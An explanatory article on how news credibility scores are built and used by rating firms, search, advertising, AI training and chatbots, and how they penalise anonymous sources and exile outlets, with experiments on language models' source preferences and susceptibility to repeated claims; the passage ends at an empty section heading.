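# Automated source credibility scoring and its effects on whistleblowing and dissent

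## What is source credibility scoring, and where is it used?

Source credibility scoring assigns a news outlet, author or other source a number or grade for trustworthiness before anyone checks a particular claim. Rating companies sell these scores, search engines and advertisers use them, and some developers now build them into chatbots. People often judge the sources, and software usually applies the scores to more pages than any staff could read.

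Suppose a nurse copies hospital records that list more deaths from an infection than the hospital has reported, and gives them to a small news site. The editor meets the nurse and promises to keep the nurse's name secret. The site's reporters, who write under pseudonyms, publish the story with some of the records attached, and the health ministry denies it the same afternoon. A reader who sees the story that evening has to weigh the word of an unfamiliar website against the ministry's. The nurse may be right, or the records may be forged, and the reader has no quick way to find out.

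### Outlets, articles and claims

A score that helped this reader could rate the site, the article, or the claim that the hospital under-reported deaths. These three ratings could easily differ, because how careful a site usually is doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true.

Most existing scores describe the outlet. Journalists at NewsGuard, the best-known rating company, have graded news sites since 2018. Microsoft warns teachers who use the ratings in class that the company "rates entire sites, not each specific article". The Seattle Times has a perfect score, but it also prints opinion columns that a student might mistake for reporting. Research on AI training data gives a rough idea of how much a site's general quality reveals about any one page. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) ran ten automatic classifiers over some three million web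 pages to grade how useful or relevant each would be for training AI models. Between 43 and 62 per cent of the variation in grades lay between sites, and the rest lay between pages of the same site. Usefulness for training is different from truth, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they suggest that a site-wide score holds real information about a page and misses a great deal.

Scoring individual articles is less common. In one trial with European public broadcasters, *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) drew thirty news articles at random from the broadcasters' shared collection, had several language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) rate their credibility on several dimensions, and compared the ratings with those of human experts.

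A claim-level score rates how well the evidence supports one statement, whoever made it. One example was Objection, a startup that charged a fee for its AI system to rule on individual published statements until its site went down in late May 2026, according to The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (2026). NewsGuard works at both levels, scoring outlets and keeping a catalogue of more than 64,000 instances of false claims.

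Scores also differ in who produces them. In the older method, people rate sources using a checklist and software applies the ratings. NewsGuard says its analysts' ratings cover more than 35,000 sources that account for over 95 per cent of what people engage with online. An analyst may review a site only occasionally, but software attaches the score to every link to that site until the next review. Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating organisation, also relies on human reviewers but uses its own formula.

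In the newer method, software produces the score. Human rating is slow and expensive, which *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) gives as one reason for interest in automated scoring. The study had language models judge the reliability and political leaning of 2,302 news outlets, then compared their judgements and methods with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Other software also considers a site's links with the rest of the web. CrediBench, a 2025 project that Ostendorff describes, trains a neural network on a map of links with 45 million nodes to predict how credible a source is.

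The two methods can also be combined. Gina Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, proposes that journalists write down the steps a determined fact-checker would take with an unfamiliar site (checking when it began, who works there, who links to it and how it corrects errors) and have an AI system carry them out. Chua, of the Tow-Knight Center, a journalism institute, sees the audit trail as the main advantage, because an editor could read why the system marked a site down and disagree.

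### Five places where a score takes effect

Credibility scores affect the label readers see on a story, how search results and feeds rank it, where ads are placed, which data is used to train AI models, and which sources a chatbot uses in its answers.

Labels are the most visible use of credibility scores. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension, which already showed scores beside links in search results and social feeds, would also show them beside the sources that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension displayed a score of 15 out of 100 next to the citation. A label leaves the story in place and lets the reader decide, but only readers who install and pay for the extension see NewsGuard's labels.

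Search ranking affects everyone who uses a search engine. Google has more than 10,000 people rate web pages according to a common rulebook, but their ratings do not move any page up or down. Google uses them to test proposed changes to its search engine, by having raters compare the current results with the altered ones. In May 2026 John Mueller of Google repeated that the rulebook is not a guide to ranking, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Even so, the raters' idea of a trustworthy page presumably shapes the results over time, because Google uses their judgments to help evaluate its changes.

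A site with a low credibility score can lose advertising revenue. Most online ads are sold through automated auctions, and a buyer's software can exclude a site before bidding starts. Trend Hunter's *NewsGuard Partners With Pangram to Launch AI Content Farm Tool* describes a recent example. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting machine-written text, scans and scores whole sites. NewsGuard's analysts then review the suspected content farms, and advertisers can block the confirmed ones through The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform. Readers would not notice the block, at least until the site ran out of money.

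Source scoring also affects the training data of language models, where it is less visible to the public. These models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages in bulk. Common Crawl cannot copy every page, so it decides which sites to visit, and how deeply, mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure that is higher for sites that can be reached from the rest of the web in fewer links. It scores a site's standing without considering what the pages contain.

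Link centrality is a weak guide to quality. Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Visiting sites in order of centrality gathered between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-grade pages as visiting them at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler that knew every site's quality in advance gathered four to eight times as many as random visits. In a separate simulation of how deeply to crawl, reading three pages from each site and then going deeper into the best ones did far better than ranking by links. At small budgets, it gathered up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same shallow depth. The nurse's outlet probably has few inbound links, so it would do better under a policy that samples its pages than under one that ranks by links.

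Finally, a score can determine which sources a chatbot uses. NewsGuard AI, a news chatbot that the company launched in June 2026, answers only from about 12,000 publishers that its journalists have vetted. NewsGuard excludes sites that score below 60 out of 100, promote provably false claims, or are run by hostile foreign powers. Someone who asked the chatbot about the hospital deaths would not get the nurse's story unless the small site had passed the vetting or a listed outlet had picked the story up. General-purpose chatbots have no such published threshold, but their underlying models may favour a statement because of whom it is attributed to, a tendency known as source preference.

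### Why people want scores

Demand for credibility scoring comes first from the quantity of false and machine-made material. NewsGuard counts 6.3 million articles that a single Russian influence operation published in 2025 to spread 207 false claims, intended largely for machines to read. AI models that search the web or learn from it take in such articles and may repeat them. In NewsGuard tests reported in May 2026, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79 per cent of the time when prompted on controversial news topics. NewsGuard sells a remedy for the problem it measures. Its prompts also deliberately involve false claims, so the figure does not estimate how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, also describes state propaganda sites that imitate legitimate media in order to reach AI models. Outsiders can at least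 flag a post on a social network, but the article notes that a false claim inside a chatbot's answer leaves them almost nothing to trace.

Chua recounts a Washington Post investigation of The Ballot Brief, a one-person website that became a key source for chatbots answering questions about the 2026 US elections. Its owner had no bad intentions, but the site contained errors that appeared in the chatbots' answers. Chua thinks the chatbots favored the site because of how its pages were structured, whether or not the content was reliable. After the Post raised the matter, ChatGPT's citations of the site fell sharply, a correction that a scoring system would make automatically for thousands of sites.

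Readers also lack the time to check sources themselves. Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) tells its paid raters to spend a few minutes examining each page and then to research the reputation of the site behind it, using sources that the site did not write. Hardly anyone reads the news that way, and more and more people do not visit the original page at all. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information. The technology writer John Battelle, an early adviser to NewsGuard who holds shares in it, notes in *How Can You Trust the News?* (2026) that more than half of the Reuters Institute's respondents now get their news mainly from platforms where algorithms choose what appears.

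Public trust in the news media is also low. In September 2026 the polling firm Gallup found that 67 per cent of Americans had not very much trust in the news media or none, a slight improvement on the year before. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Trust Business* counts NewsGuard among an industry of nonprofits and companies that has grown up in response. If readers disbelieve every outlet by default, a score that separates a decent local paper from a hoax site helps the local paper.

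### Whistleblowers, leakers and dissenters

The nurse's story combines whistleblowing, leaking and dissent, which people often confuse. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to an employer, an authority or the public. Many whistleblowers never contact a journalist or hand over a document; a nurse who rang the hospital's own hotline would count. Leaking means making a record public without its owner's permission. A leaker may be a hacker, or a minister's aide testing how voters will react to a new tax. Dissent means disagreeing with the official account, the version of events given by the institution in charge, and it can rely entirely on public information. For example, a doctor dissents if he argues under his own name, from published statistics, that the ministry's infection figures are too low. He is also making a minority claim if most recognised authorities reject what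 he says or do not yet accept it. The nurse is both a whistleblower and a leaker, and the story contradicts the official account, so a scoring system can mark it down for its unnamed source, its documents or its conclusion.

"Anonymous source" is a similarly loose phrase. Journalists use it for anyone a story does not name, but usually the source is confidential, meaning the reporter knows who the person is and has agreed not to tell. A source is strictly anonymous only if nobody knows who it is, as with an unsigned letter. An article in Salon (2026) stresses that editors must know a source's identity before they publish such a story, and cites Watergate and the first reports of torture at Abu Ghraib as journalism that depended on unnamed people. Bob Woodward of the Washington Post knew that his most famous Watergate source was Mark Felt, a senior FBI official. The nurse is also a confidential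 source, because the editor has met the nurse and can check a staff record. The reporters' pseudonyms are a separate matter, since they hide the reporters' identities from the public. A rating system that uses only the published page may find it hard to tell these situations apart.

That difficulty matters because most signs of trustworthiness are signs of identity and standing. For its experiments on language models, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) adopts two terms from credibility research: presumed credibility, which people grant a source on general assumptions about it, and reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report. A rater can assess both without looking at the hospital records. NewsGuard's criteria include whether a site discloses its owners, names who is in charge and gives information about its authors. Google's raters look for who is responsible for a page, what independent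 sources think of them and, on subjects such as health, whether the content agrees with well-established expert consensus. Google does allow for "a legitimate reason for anonymity", and tells raters not to count a small site's lack of reputation against it. But a nurse who gives a name may lose a job, which is why Novara Media's *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists* (2026) calls unnamed sources a valuable part of reporting on the powerful. A new site cannot have a long record, whereas a ministry has both a name and a record whether or not it is telling the truth. Forgers also have reasons to hide, so a rater who stopped counting missing names would let them through along with the nurse.

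## How is an outlet's score calculated, and what does anonymity cost it?

A news outlet loses a calculable number of points for withholding names. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check both publish their scoring rules, so an outsider can apply them to an invented case. Suppose that journalists who fled an authoritarian country run a small news site about prisons and corruption back home. They have never published a false story. Because their relatives still live there, the reporters use pseudonyms and the site names no owner, editor or city. A propaganda site might look just like it. The rules applied below are the companies' own, but the marks this outlet gets under them are the author's assumptions.

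### Pass or fail at NewsGuard

Trained journalists check each site against the nine criteria in NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, which the company last updated in April 2026. A site gets all or none of the points for each criterion. NewsGuard accepts that this makes some scores less precise, but says partial credit is not feasible when people rate thousands of sites. If an analyst thinks a site may fail a criterion, the company asks the publisher for comment. A senior editor and both chief executives then review the written explanation, called a Nutrition Label, before it appears.

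| What the site must do | Points | Exile outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Pass |
| Gather and present information responsibly | 18 | Pass or fail |
| Correct its errors | 12.5 | Pass |
| Keep news and opinion apart | 12.5 | Pass |
| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 | Pass |
| Disclose ownership and financing | 7.5 | Fail |
| Label advertising | 7.5 | Pass |
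| Say who is in charge | 5 | Fail |
| Name its content creators | 5 | Fail |
| Total | 100 | 82.5 or 64.5 |

The exile outlet fails three criteria and scores 82.5, which is labeled "Generally Credible". It loses no points for hiding its location, because no criterion requires disclosing it. But marking is all-or-nothing, so an outlet that makes a partial disclosure can still lose all the points for a criterion. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, NewsGuard deducts the full 7.5 points from the Free Beacon, a conservative news site, because it discloses its owner on the terms-of-service page, where few readers would look.

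The exile outlet loses 17.5 points, and NewsGuard has doubts about the five it loses for not naming its content creators. Some publications have told the company that they withhold reporters' names for fear of reprisals. NewsGuard grants that this is sometimes "a legitimate concern", but believes that journalists should generally stand behind their work. A highly professional site in a dangerous country will therefore get 95 instead of 100, which the company calls a weakness of its system. The small site in the nurse's story, whose reporters also use pseudonyms, would get the same 95 if it passed everything else. The exile outlet's owner and editors have just as much reason to hide, but the company's admission doesn't cover the other 12.5 points, which the outlet loses for not identifying them.

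The company already has a way to waive such penalties. When it decides a criterion does not apply to a site, it enters "N/A" and awards the points anyway, as it does on the advertising criterion for a site without ads. It could do the same for outlets whose staff are in danger. Analysts would then have to judge which outlets were really in danger, and a propaganda site could claim to be in danger as easily as an exile outlet. A blunt rule seems a fair way to avoid these problems when a site loses five points, but it is harder to justify when the site loses 17.5.

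The outlet may lose more points for anonymous sources than for anonymous staff. A site can fail the 18-point criterion if it "predominantly cites anonymous sources whose connection to the information is not clearly described". NewsGuard presumably counts any unnamed source as anonymous, even one whose identity the reporter knows. A site may quote unnamed people as often as it likes if it explains how they know what they claim, so "a guard who saw the transfer list" is acceptable and "sources say" is not. But only a few guards may have seen the list, and a description that satisfies the analyst may also help the secret police identify the source. If the editors keep their descriptions vague and fail the criterion, the outlet's score falls to 64.5, or "Credible with Exceptions". NewsGuard calls sites below 60 unreliable.

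Another rule could push it under that line. A site more than a year old fails on corrections unless it has published at least one a year, even if it has a written corrections policy. Read literally, this penalises an outlet that has had nothing to correct. In practice, every newsroom misspells a name now and then, and posting one such correction a year would be enough. An exile outlet that did not know this, and also failed on sourcing, would score 52 even if it had never published a false story.

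NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear, credible evidence contradicts it. A site that accurately quotes someone else's false claim without presenting it as fact generally keeps its 22 points, though it may lose the 18 for sourcing if it regularly leaves such claims unchallenged. NewsGuard makes an exception for state media, and "in some cases" will fail a government-owned outlet on the 22-point criterion for accurately but uncritically quoting its owner's false claims, especially if the outlet has no effective charter letting it publish independently. This exception does not cover a privately owned paper that prints a ministry's false denial word for word.

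The 22-point criterion doesn't catch every state outlet either. China Daily, which belongs to the Chinese state, keeps the 22 points and scores 44.5. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Washington Free Beacon that China Daily's false claims were not frequent enough for it to fail. He conceded that some of its claims may be false but impossible to disprove, because China controls the evidence, and said the alternative was to guess. This is a reasonable position, and it also protects the exile outlet, since nobody outside can disprove its stories about a closed prison. The scores also put the outlets in the right order. Even at 52, the exile outlet scores higher than China Daily and far higher than TASS.

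### Weights, traffic and age at Media Bias/Fact Check

Media Bias/Fact Check scores an outlet from 0 to 10 in four categories, where 0 is best, and takes a weighted average. Its *Methodology* gives failed fact checks 40 per cent of the weight, sourcing 25, transparency 25, and one-sidedness 10. A reviewer reads at least ten headlines and five full stories, and the primary editor makes the final decision on the rating. The company does not let AI tools choose sources, weigh evidence or assign scores.

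The exile outlet gets 0 for fact checks because it has published nothing false. It gets 5 for sourcing because outlets that regularly make factual claims without named sources, documents or other means of verification generally score 5 or worse. Transparency covers an "About" page, ownership, funding, authors and location. If the outlet has an "About" page and explains its funding in general terms, it discloses two of the five and gets another 5. It gets 3 for one-sidedness because it slants slightly against the regime.

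(0 × 0.40) + (5 × 0.25) + (5 × 0.25) + (3 × 0.10) = 2.8

Scores from 2.0 to 4.4 count as "Mostly Factual". If the outlet had disclosed everything, its transparency mark would be 0 and its average 1.55, which is "High", so secrecy lowers its rating by one level. An outlet with no failed fact checks can't average worse than 6.0, even with the worst possible marks in the other three categories. That average is still "Mixed", two levels above the bottom.

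Other rules on the same page can override the formula. Poor transparency "typically" lowers the factual rating by one or two levels, but Media Bias/Fact Check does not say whether this is added to the 25 per cent weight or describes its effect. In severe cases, where nobody can independently establish who owns, funds, writes or edits a site, the reviewer may class it as "Questionable", which automatically means low credibility. Two careful reviewers could therefore place the exile outlet anywhere from "Mostly Factual" to "Questionable".

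The word "independently" may leave room for outlets with unnamed editors. A press-freedom group that knew the editors could vouch for them without publishing their names, much as an editor vouches for a confidential source. The Lenfest Institute's *The Creator Journalism Trust Framework*, a checklist for judging people who publish news on their own, lists "anonymous with no verifiable background" as a serious warning sign, which similarly leaves room for an unnamed person whose background someone can verify.

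The category with the most weight is less informative for small outlets than it looks. Reviewers count uncorrected failures over the past five years, relying mainly on established fact-checking organisations, and ten failures earn the worst mark however much the outlet publishes. Fact-checkers rarely check obscure sites, so the exile outlet's 0 may mean that its stories are true or that nobody has checked them, and a small hoax site could also get a 0. Reviewers look for undocumented falsehoods themselves, but they may sample as few as five stories and will miss many.

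Media Bias/Fact Check also gives outlets a separate credibility rating of up to 10 points. Up to 4 points come from the factual rating, up to 3 from political neutrality, up to 2 from traffic, and 1 from having existed for ten years. The bias scale rests mostly on economic and social policy, so the exile outlet, which covers prisons, would probably count as "Least Biased" and earn the full 3 points. It would get 2 more for "Mostly Factual" and none for traffic or age, for a total of 5, or medium credibility. If it named everyone, it would get 6, which is high.

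In its own worked examples, Media Bias/Fact Check gives Reuters the full 10 points and the Bangkok Post 5. The Bangkok Post's score matches the exile outlet's even though its factual rating is only "Mixed", because its size and age make up the difference. Counting size and age makes some sense, since critics have had many chances to find errors in a large, old outlet. But they are poor evidence about a new site, such as one set up after a crackdown.

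The rating also subtracts one point for outlets from countries with limited freedom and two for those from countries with "total oppression". The deduction makes sense for newspapers that work under a censor. An exile outlet no longer does, but if it hides its location, a reviewer may assign it to the country it writes about. Its score would then drop to 3 points, or to 2, which is low credibility, if the reviewer had also cut its factual rating to "Mixed" for secrecy.

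Raters have good reason to distrust secrecy. Media Bias/Fact Check had reviewed 10,808 sources by July 2026, and its current list rates 3,160 as low in credibility. It says many of these do not clearly disclose their owner, authors, funding or location. It has also documented more than a thousand sites from politically connected networks, which often imitate local newspapers but lack sourcing, transparency or original reporting. Sites that hide such details from their readers may outnumber exile outlets hiding from the police by dozens to one. A rater who knows nothing else about a site is right to lower its score for missing names, but it is hard to decide how much further the rater should look.

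### Counting links

The Factual, a former service, used software without analysts to score more than 10,000 articles a day for credibility. The factors included how extensively an article cited sources, how neutral its tone was, and whether its author had expertise in the topic. Two stories in the New York Times could get different grades. The average article scored 56, and 95 per cent scored between 28 and 85.

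The Factual told readers that articles with very few links "will rank poorly". It admitted that this might seem unfair, but said that linking to good sources is easy online and that journalists ought to do it. That argument works for a story about a published budget or court ruling, but a reporter who has a confidential source, or who is the first to describe a document, has nothing to link to. Other outlets can then rewrite the story with a link to the original and score better on sourcing. A pseudonymous author would probably also do badly on expertise, since the software could hardly connect the byline to a career. The Factual planned an update to reward the journalists whom others cite most, which would have favoured people who break stories, but only after other outlets had taken the story up.

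### From an analyst's judgement to an automatic decision

People decide the ratings at NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, but those who use the ratings seldom look at the reasoning. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the US Federal Trade Commission, cites an advertising-industry study in which the average automated campaign ran on 44,000 websites. No buyer can inspect that many, so the buyer's software checks a list. At the time, NewsGuard had rated 38,742 sources, of which 12,765 were websites. An unreviewed site is unaffected if an advertiser uses the list only to avoid badly rated sites, but however good it is, it earns nothing from an advertiser who buys space only on well-rated ones.

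NewsGuard takes no fees from the sites it rates. Its *Report March 2026* (2026) lists its paying customers as platforms, ad agencies, brands, media-monitoring firms, AI companies, government bodies and researchers, among others. Some well-known deals are probably out of date. NewsGuard (2020) announced that it would supply data to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and its *Microsoft’s Copilot* (2024) presents its ratings as an input to the answers of Microsoft's chatbot. According to The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard*, Microsoft publicly distanced itself from NewsGuard in February 2025, after Senator Ted Cruz demanded answers, and later removed references to NewsGuard from its website.

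Some accounts of NewsGuard's influence on chatbots are also exaggerated. Skibinski told the Washington Free Beacon that AI companies license only its data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not its ratings of domestic news sites. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they do not train models on NewsGuard data. Based on what has been disclosed, a low rating would therefore hurt an exile outlet more through advertisers than through the large AI companies.

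The exception is NewsGuard's own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which draws its answers only from vetted publishers. NewsGuard (2026) says it also checks the answers against its catalogue of false claims and splits revenue equally with the publishers cited. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported that the company extended the service to France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom in September.

The chatbot applies a yes-or-no cutoff at 60 on a 100-point scale. The exile outlet passes with 82.5 or 64.5 and fails with 52, so a single posted correction could decide whether the chatbot's readers see its stories. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) studied successive versions of the database in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*. They found that the ratings had been fairly stable since 2022, but that sorting sites into "trustworthy" and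 "untrustworthy" could undermine the validity of research results. Jana Lasser, one of the researchers, explains in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* that the measured amount of untrustworthy information can swing widely as the database changes, and she recommends using the point score instead.

Besides news outlets, the vetted list also includes the information pages of state and local governments, hospital systems and research universities that NewsGuard assesses as credible. The chatbot could therefore give the hospital's own account of the infection deaths while the small site that published the nurse's records was still waiting for a review.

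### Combined scores

Other organisations merge several ratings into one. Science Feedback, a non-profit that reviews claims about science, converts each rater's verdicts to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. Its *Consensus Credibility Scores* cover 24,118 web domains. Combining ratings is meant to cover more sites and dilute the bias of any one rater. It probably does dilute bias for sites that many raters have scored.

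A single rating has more effect on an outlet that few others have rated. "Mostly Factual" at Media Bias/Fact Check becomes 0.6 on the common scale, and "High" becomes 0.8. If nobody else has rated the exile outlet, its secrecy therefore lowers its score by 0.2, enough to move it from "most reliable" to "generally reliable", and users of the combined score cannot see why. The same opinion can also count twice. Science Feedback uses Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings both directly and through a set of combined ratings by Lin and colleagues that includes them.

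Under the other inputs, the world's leading universities receive a 1, on the assumption that they publish credible information. News outlets also receive a 1 if at least half of the people surveyed in their country trust them and fewer than a quarter distrust them, a criterion that measures reputation. The score also draws on a government body's list, EUvsDisinfo, a database of Russian-linked disinformation that the European Union's diplomatic service maintains.

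Science Feedback also converts fact checks of individual articles into site scores. It adds up the weights of a site's flagged articles, divides by the site's monthly visitors in millions, and gives the site 0 if the result is 1.5 or more. Dividing by traffic makes sense for the BBC, which appears more than a hundred times in the data because it publishes so much and has guests who say false things, but it is severe on small sites. Five flagged articles, each with a weight of 1, give a site with 100,000 monthly visitors a result of 50 and a score of 0, while a site with 100 million visitors gets a result of 0.05 and a score of 0.75. The calculation excludes sites with fewer than five checked articles, so it affects a site only after fact-checkers or a hostile list-maker have taken an interest in it.

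The averages then serve as training data for software that rates sites no human has examined. For *SCENT*, Science Feedback mapped the links among its rated domains and some 717,000 others, then trained a neural network to predict a domain's score from its position in the map, since unreliable sites tend to link to each other. On rated sites held back for testing, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average. That is good for ranking sites in bulk, but the recommended categories are only 0.2 wide, so an average error can easily put a site in the wrong one. The test sites also came from the expert-rated group, which Science Feedback notes tends to be well connected, so errors are probably larger for obscure sites. If most of the links to the exile outlet come from angry diaspora blogs, the software may give it a score like theirs without anyone having read its stories.

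### How closely the raters agree

Different raters' scores match fairly well, so combining them can be useful. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 domains, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets rise and fall exactly together. A single underlying score accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in the data. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) cites research in which untrained crowds gave ratings that tracked those of professional fact-checkers.

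The raters agree much more on how sites rank than on which sites fall below a given cutoff. In Lin and colleagues' data, 80 per cent of the sites rated by a group of fact-checkers scored below 0.60, compared with 29 per cent of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, another rating company. Part of the gap arises because the fact-checkers rated only 60 sites, most of them bad. Scores for the same site can also differ sharply. The progressive site Common Dreams scored 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 with the fact-checkers.

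Lin and colleagues argue that such strong agreement among raters with different criteria suggests that the differences in quality are real. This is convincing at the extremes. Reuters and Natural News, a site known for health misinformation, end up at opposite ends of the combined scale, and several teams are unlikely to have independently made the same mistake about both. But the teams are not fully independent, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to every set would carry over into the combined score. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check both deduct points for hidden owners and authors, so when both mark down the exile outlet because of this rule, their agreement adds no evidence about its stories. Agreement is also measurable only for sites that both raters have reviewed. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 domains and Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216, but only 1,691 appeared in both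 lists, and those are unlikely to include many small outlets in exile.

Outsiders would need the ratings to test any of this, but NewsGuard's licence restricts what researchers can publish. Lin and colleagues could print only five example ratings and had to leave NewsGuard's scores out of their public combined set. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models judge news brands, treats a match with Media Bias/Fact Check as agreement with "one professional standard" and notes that the ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

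Language models also agree with human raters more about the worst sites than about those in the middle. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* found that three models matched NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the outlets it rated unreliable. On outlets in Media Bias/Fact Check's medium tier, the models disagreed with the human raters and with one another. GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent of them unreliable and Llama 3.1 called 66 per cent unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more balanced. The exile outlet, with 5 points out of 10, falls in the medium tier, so GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 would probably have called it unreliable. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

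## Whom do language models believe when sources disagree?

In experiments, language models tend to side with the source of higher standing. They favour a government office over a newspaper, a newspaper over a private individual, and some well-known outlets over others even when their stories have the same content. But repeating a weak source's claim can often reverse this preference, and chatbots that search the web regularly quote obscure sites.

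People mostly ask chatbots about the world, not about whether an outlet is reliable. The chatbot often answers by searching the web, fetching a few pages and writing a reply from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. If someone asks how many patients died of an infection, the search may return both a ministry's denial and a nurse's story. The model then has to pick one account, report both or decline to answer.

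### An experiment with invented facts

With real news, it is hard to tell whether a model favours a ministry's claim because of the ministry's name or because the claim looks likelier. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert avoided this problem by inventing all their material. They made tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, a headquarters or the capacity of a hall, to produce 7,440 pairs. When the tables had no sources attached, the models picked the altered value between 49 and 54 per cent of the time, so neither version looked likelier.

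The sources were fictional too. They included newspapers named after imaginary towns, government offices such as a civil registry, ordinary personal names, and social media handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each model saw two conflicting tables and a question, and had to answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, first without sources on the tables and then with them:

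source preference = probability of A with sources − probability of A without sources

Suppose a model chooses table A with 55 per cent probability when neither table has a source, and with 70 per cent probability when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry on that pair is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any existing leaning towards A's value, and running every pair in both orders removes any tendency to choose whichever table comes first. The researchers use "preference" to mean only this shift in probability, and do not claim that the models have beliefs.

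All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available", even when the source was a social media handle. The models' combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference.

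The researchers then added a third answer, "Can't be answered", which was correct because nothing in the tables settled the question. Most models gave it only a small probability, and the three OLMo models gave it under 2 per cent. Eleven of the 13 models still produced the same ranking of sources. Most of these models would probably have named a death toll on the evening of the ministry's denial, when a careful editor would have left it open.

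The experiment is weaker evidence about the nurse's case than it first appears. A civil registry is the best place to look up a date of birth, so ranking government first on such questions is sensible. But a ministry that denies a scandal is defending itself, and nothing in the tables indicated that a source had something to hide. The researchers point out other limits. They tested the models only in English, with mostly American names and newspaper titles, and used tables, whereas a chatbot would be given prose. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason step by step first.

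Expertise can also change the ranking. The researchers cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but add that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised individuals can be more credible than the institutional view that drowns them out.

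The label "No source available" also differs from an attribution to an insider who asked not to be named, because it implies that nobody stands behind the claim. A story that attributes its figures to "a nurse on the ward, who asked not to be named" gives the source's job and implies how the source knows, and the site that published it is answerable for it. A model could treat such a claim as coming from an individual, a newspaper or no source, and the difference may be large. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, a government label gave an advantage of about 30 points over a table with no source but only about 3 over a social media user. If other models resemble it, a weak attribution hurts a claim only slightly, while a missing one hurts it a lot. Rerunning the same 7,440 pairs with a line about an unnamed insider would show how these models treat such claims.

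### Repeating a claim

The models' ranking of sources reversed when the lower-ranked side's claim appeared twice. The researchers paired a government table with a conflicting social media claim and strengthened the claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 points |
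| One table that named both users | 6 points |

In the first two cases every model came to favour the social media claim. In the third, the models kept to the government's version.

A careful reader would give more weight to a second witness than to a second copy of the same text, because only the witness adds evidence. With the models, a second user added only about 4 to 6 points, while a second copy added about 30. The models seem to respond to how much text supports a claim, and hardly at all to how many people do. If the nurse's editor found a doctor who confirmed the figures and wrote "two members of staff" in the story, the gain might be small. The ministry would probably gain much more if ten local sites pasted in its press release without checking anything.

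Propagandists benefit most directly from language models' tendency to believe repeated claims, because claims are easy to copy and a repeated one does not even need a source. In the experiment, models mostly preferred a table marked "No source available" to an attributed one once the unsourced table appeared twice. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A statement seems truer to them the second time they see it, even when they have reason to doubt its source.

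The researchers tried two remedies. First they told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of copies but usually did not restore the original order. Then they trained Gemma-3-4B to answer a prompt with a repeated table as it had answered the same prompt without the repetition. Combining this training with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition in contests between government and social media from 33 points to 7.

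The second remedy also raised the model's preference for government over social media, in cases with no repetition, from about 3 points to 9. That does little harm if the social media claim comes from a troll farm, but more if it comes from a nurse. A developer who protects a chatbot from flooding by locking in its ranking of sources also locks in the government's lead, whether or not it is deserved. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would avoid this. The researchers agree that this would work in their simple setting, but note that real pages seldom repeat each other word for word and that the software would still have to take account of who was repeating the claim.

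### An outlet's name against its text

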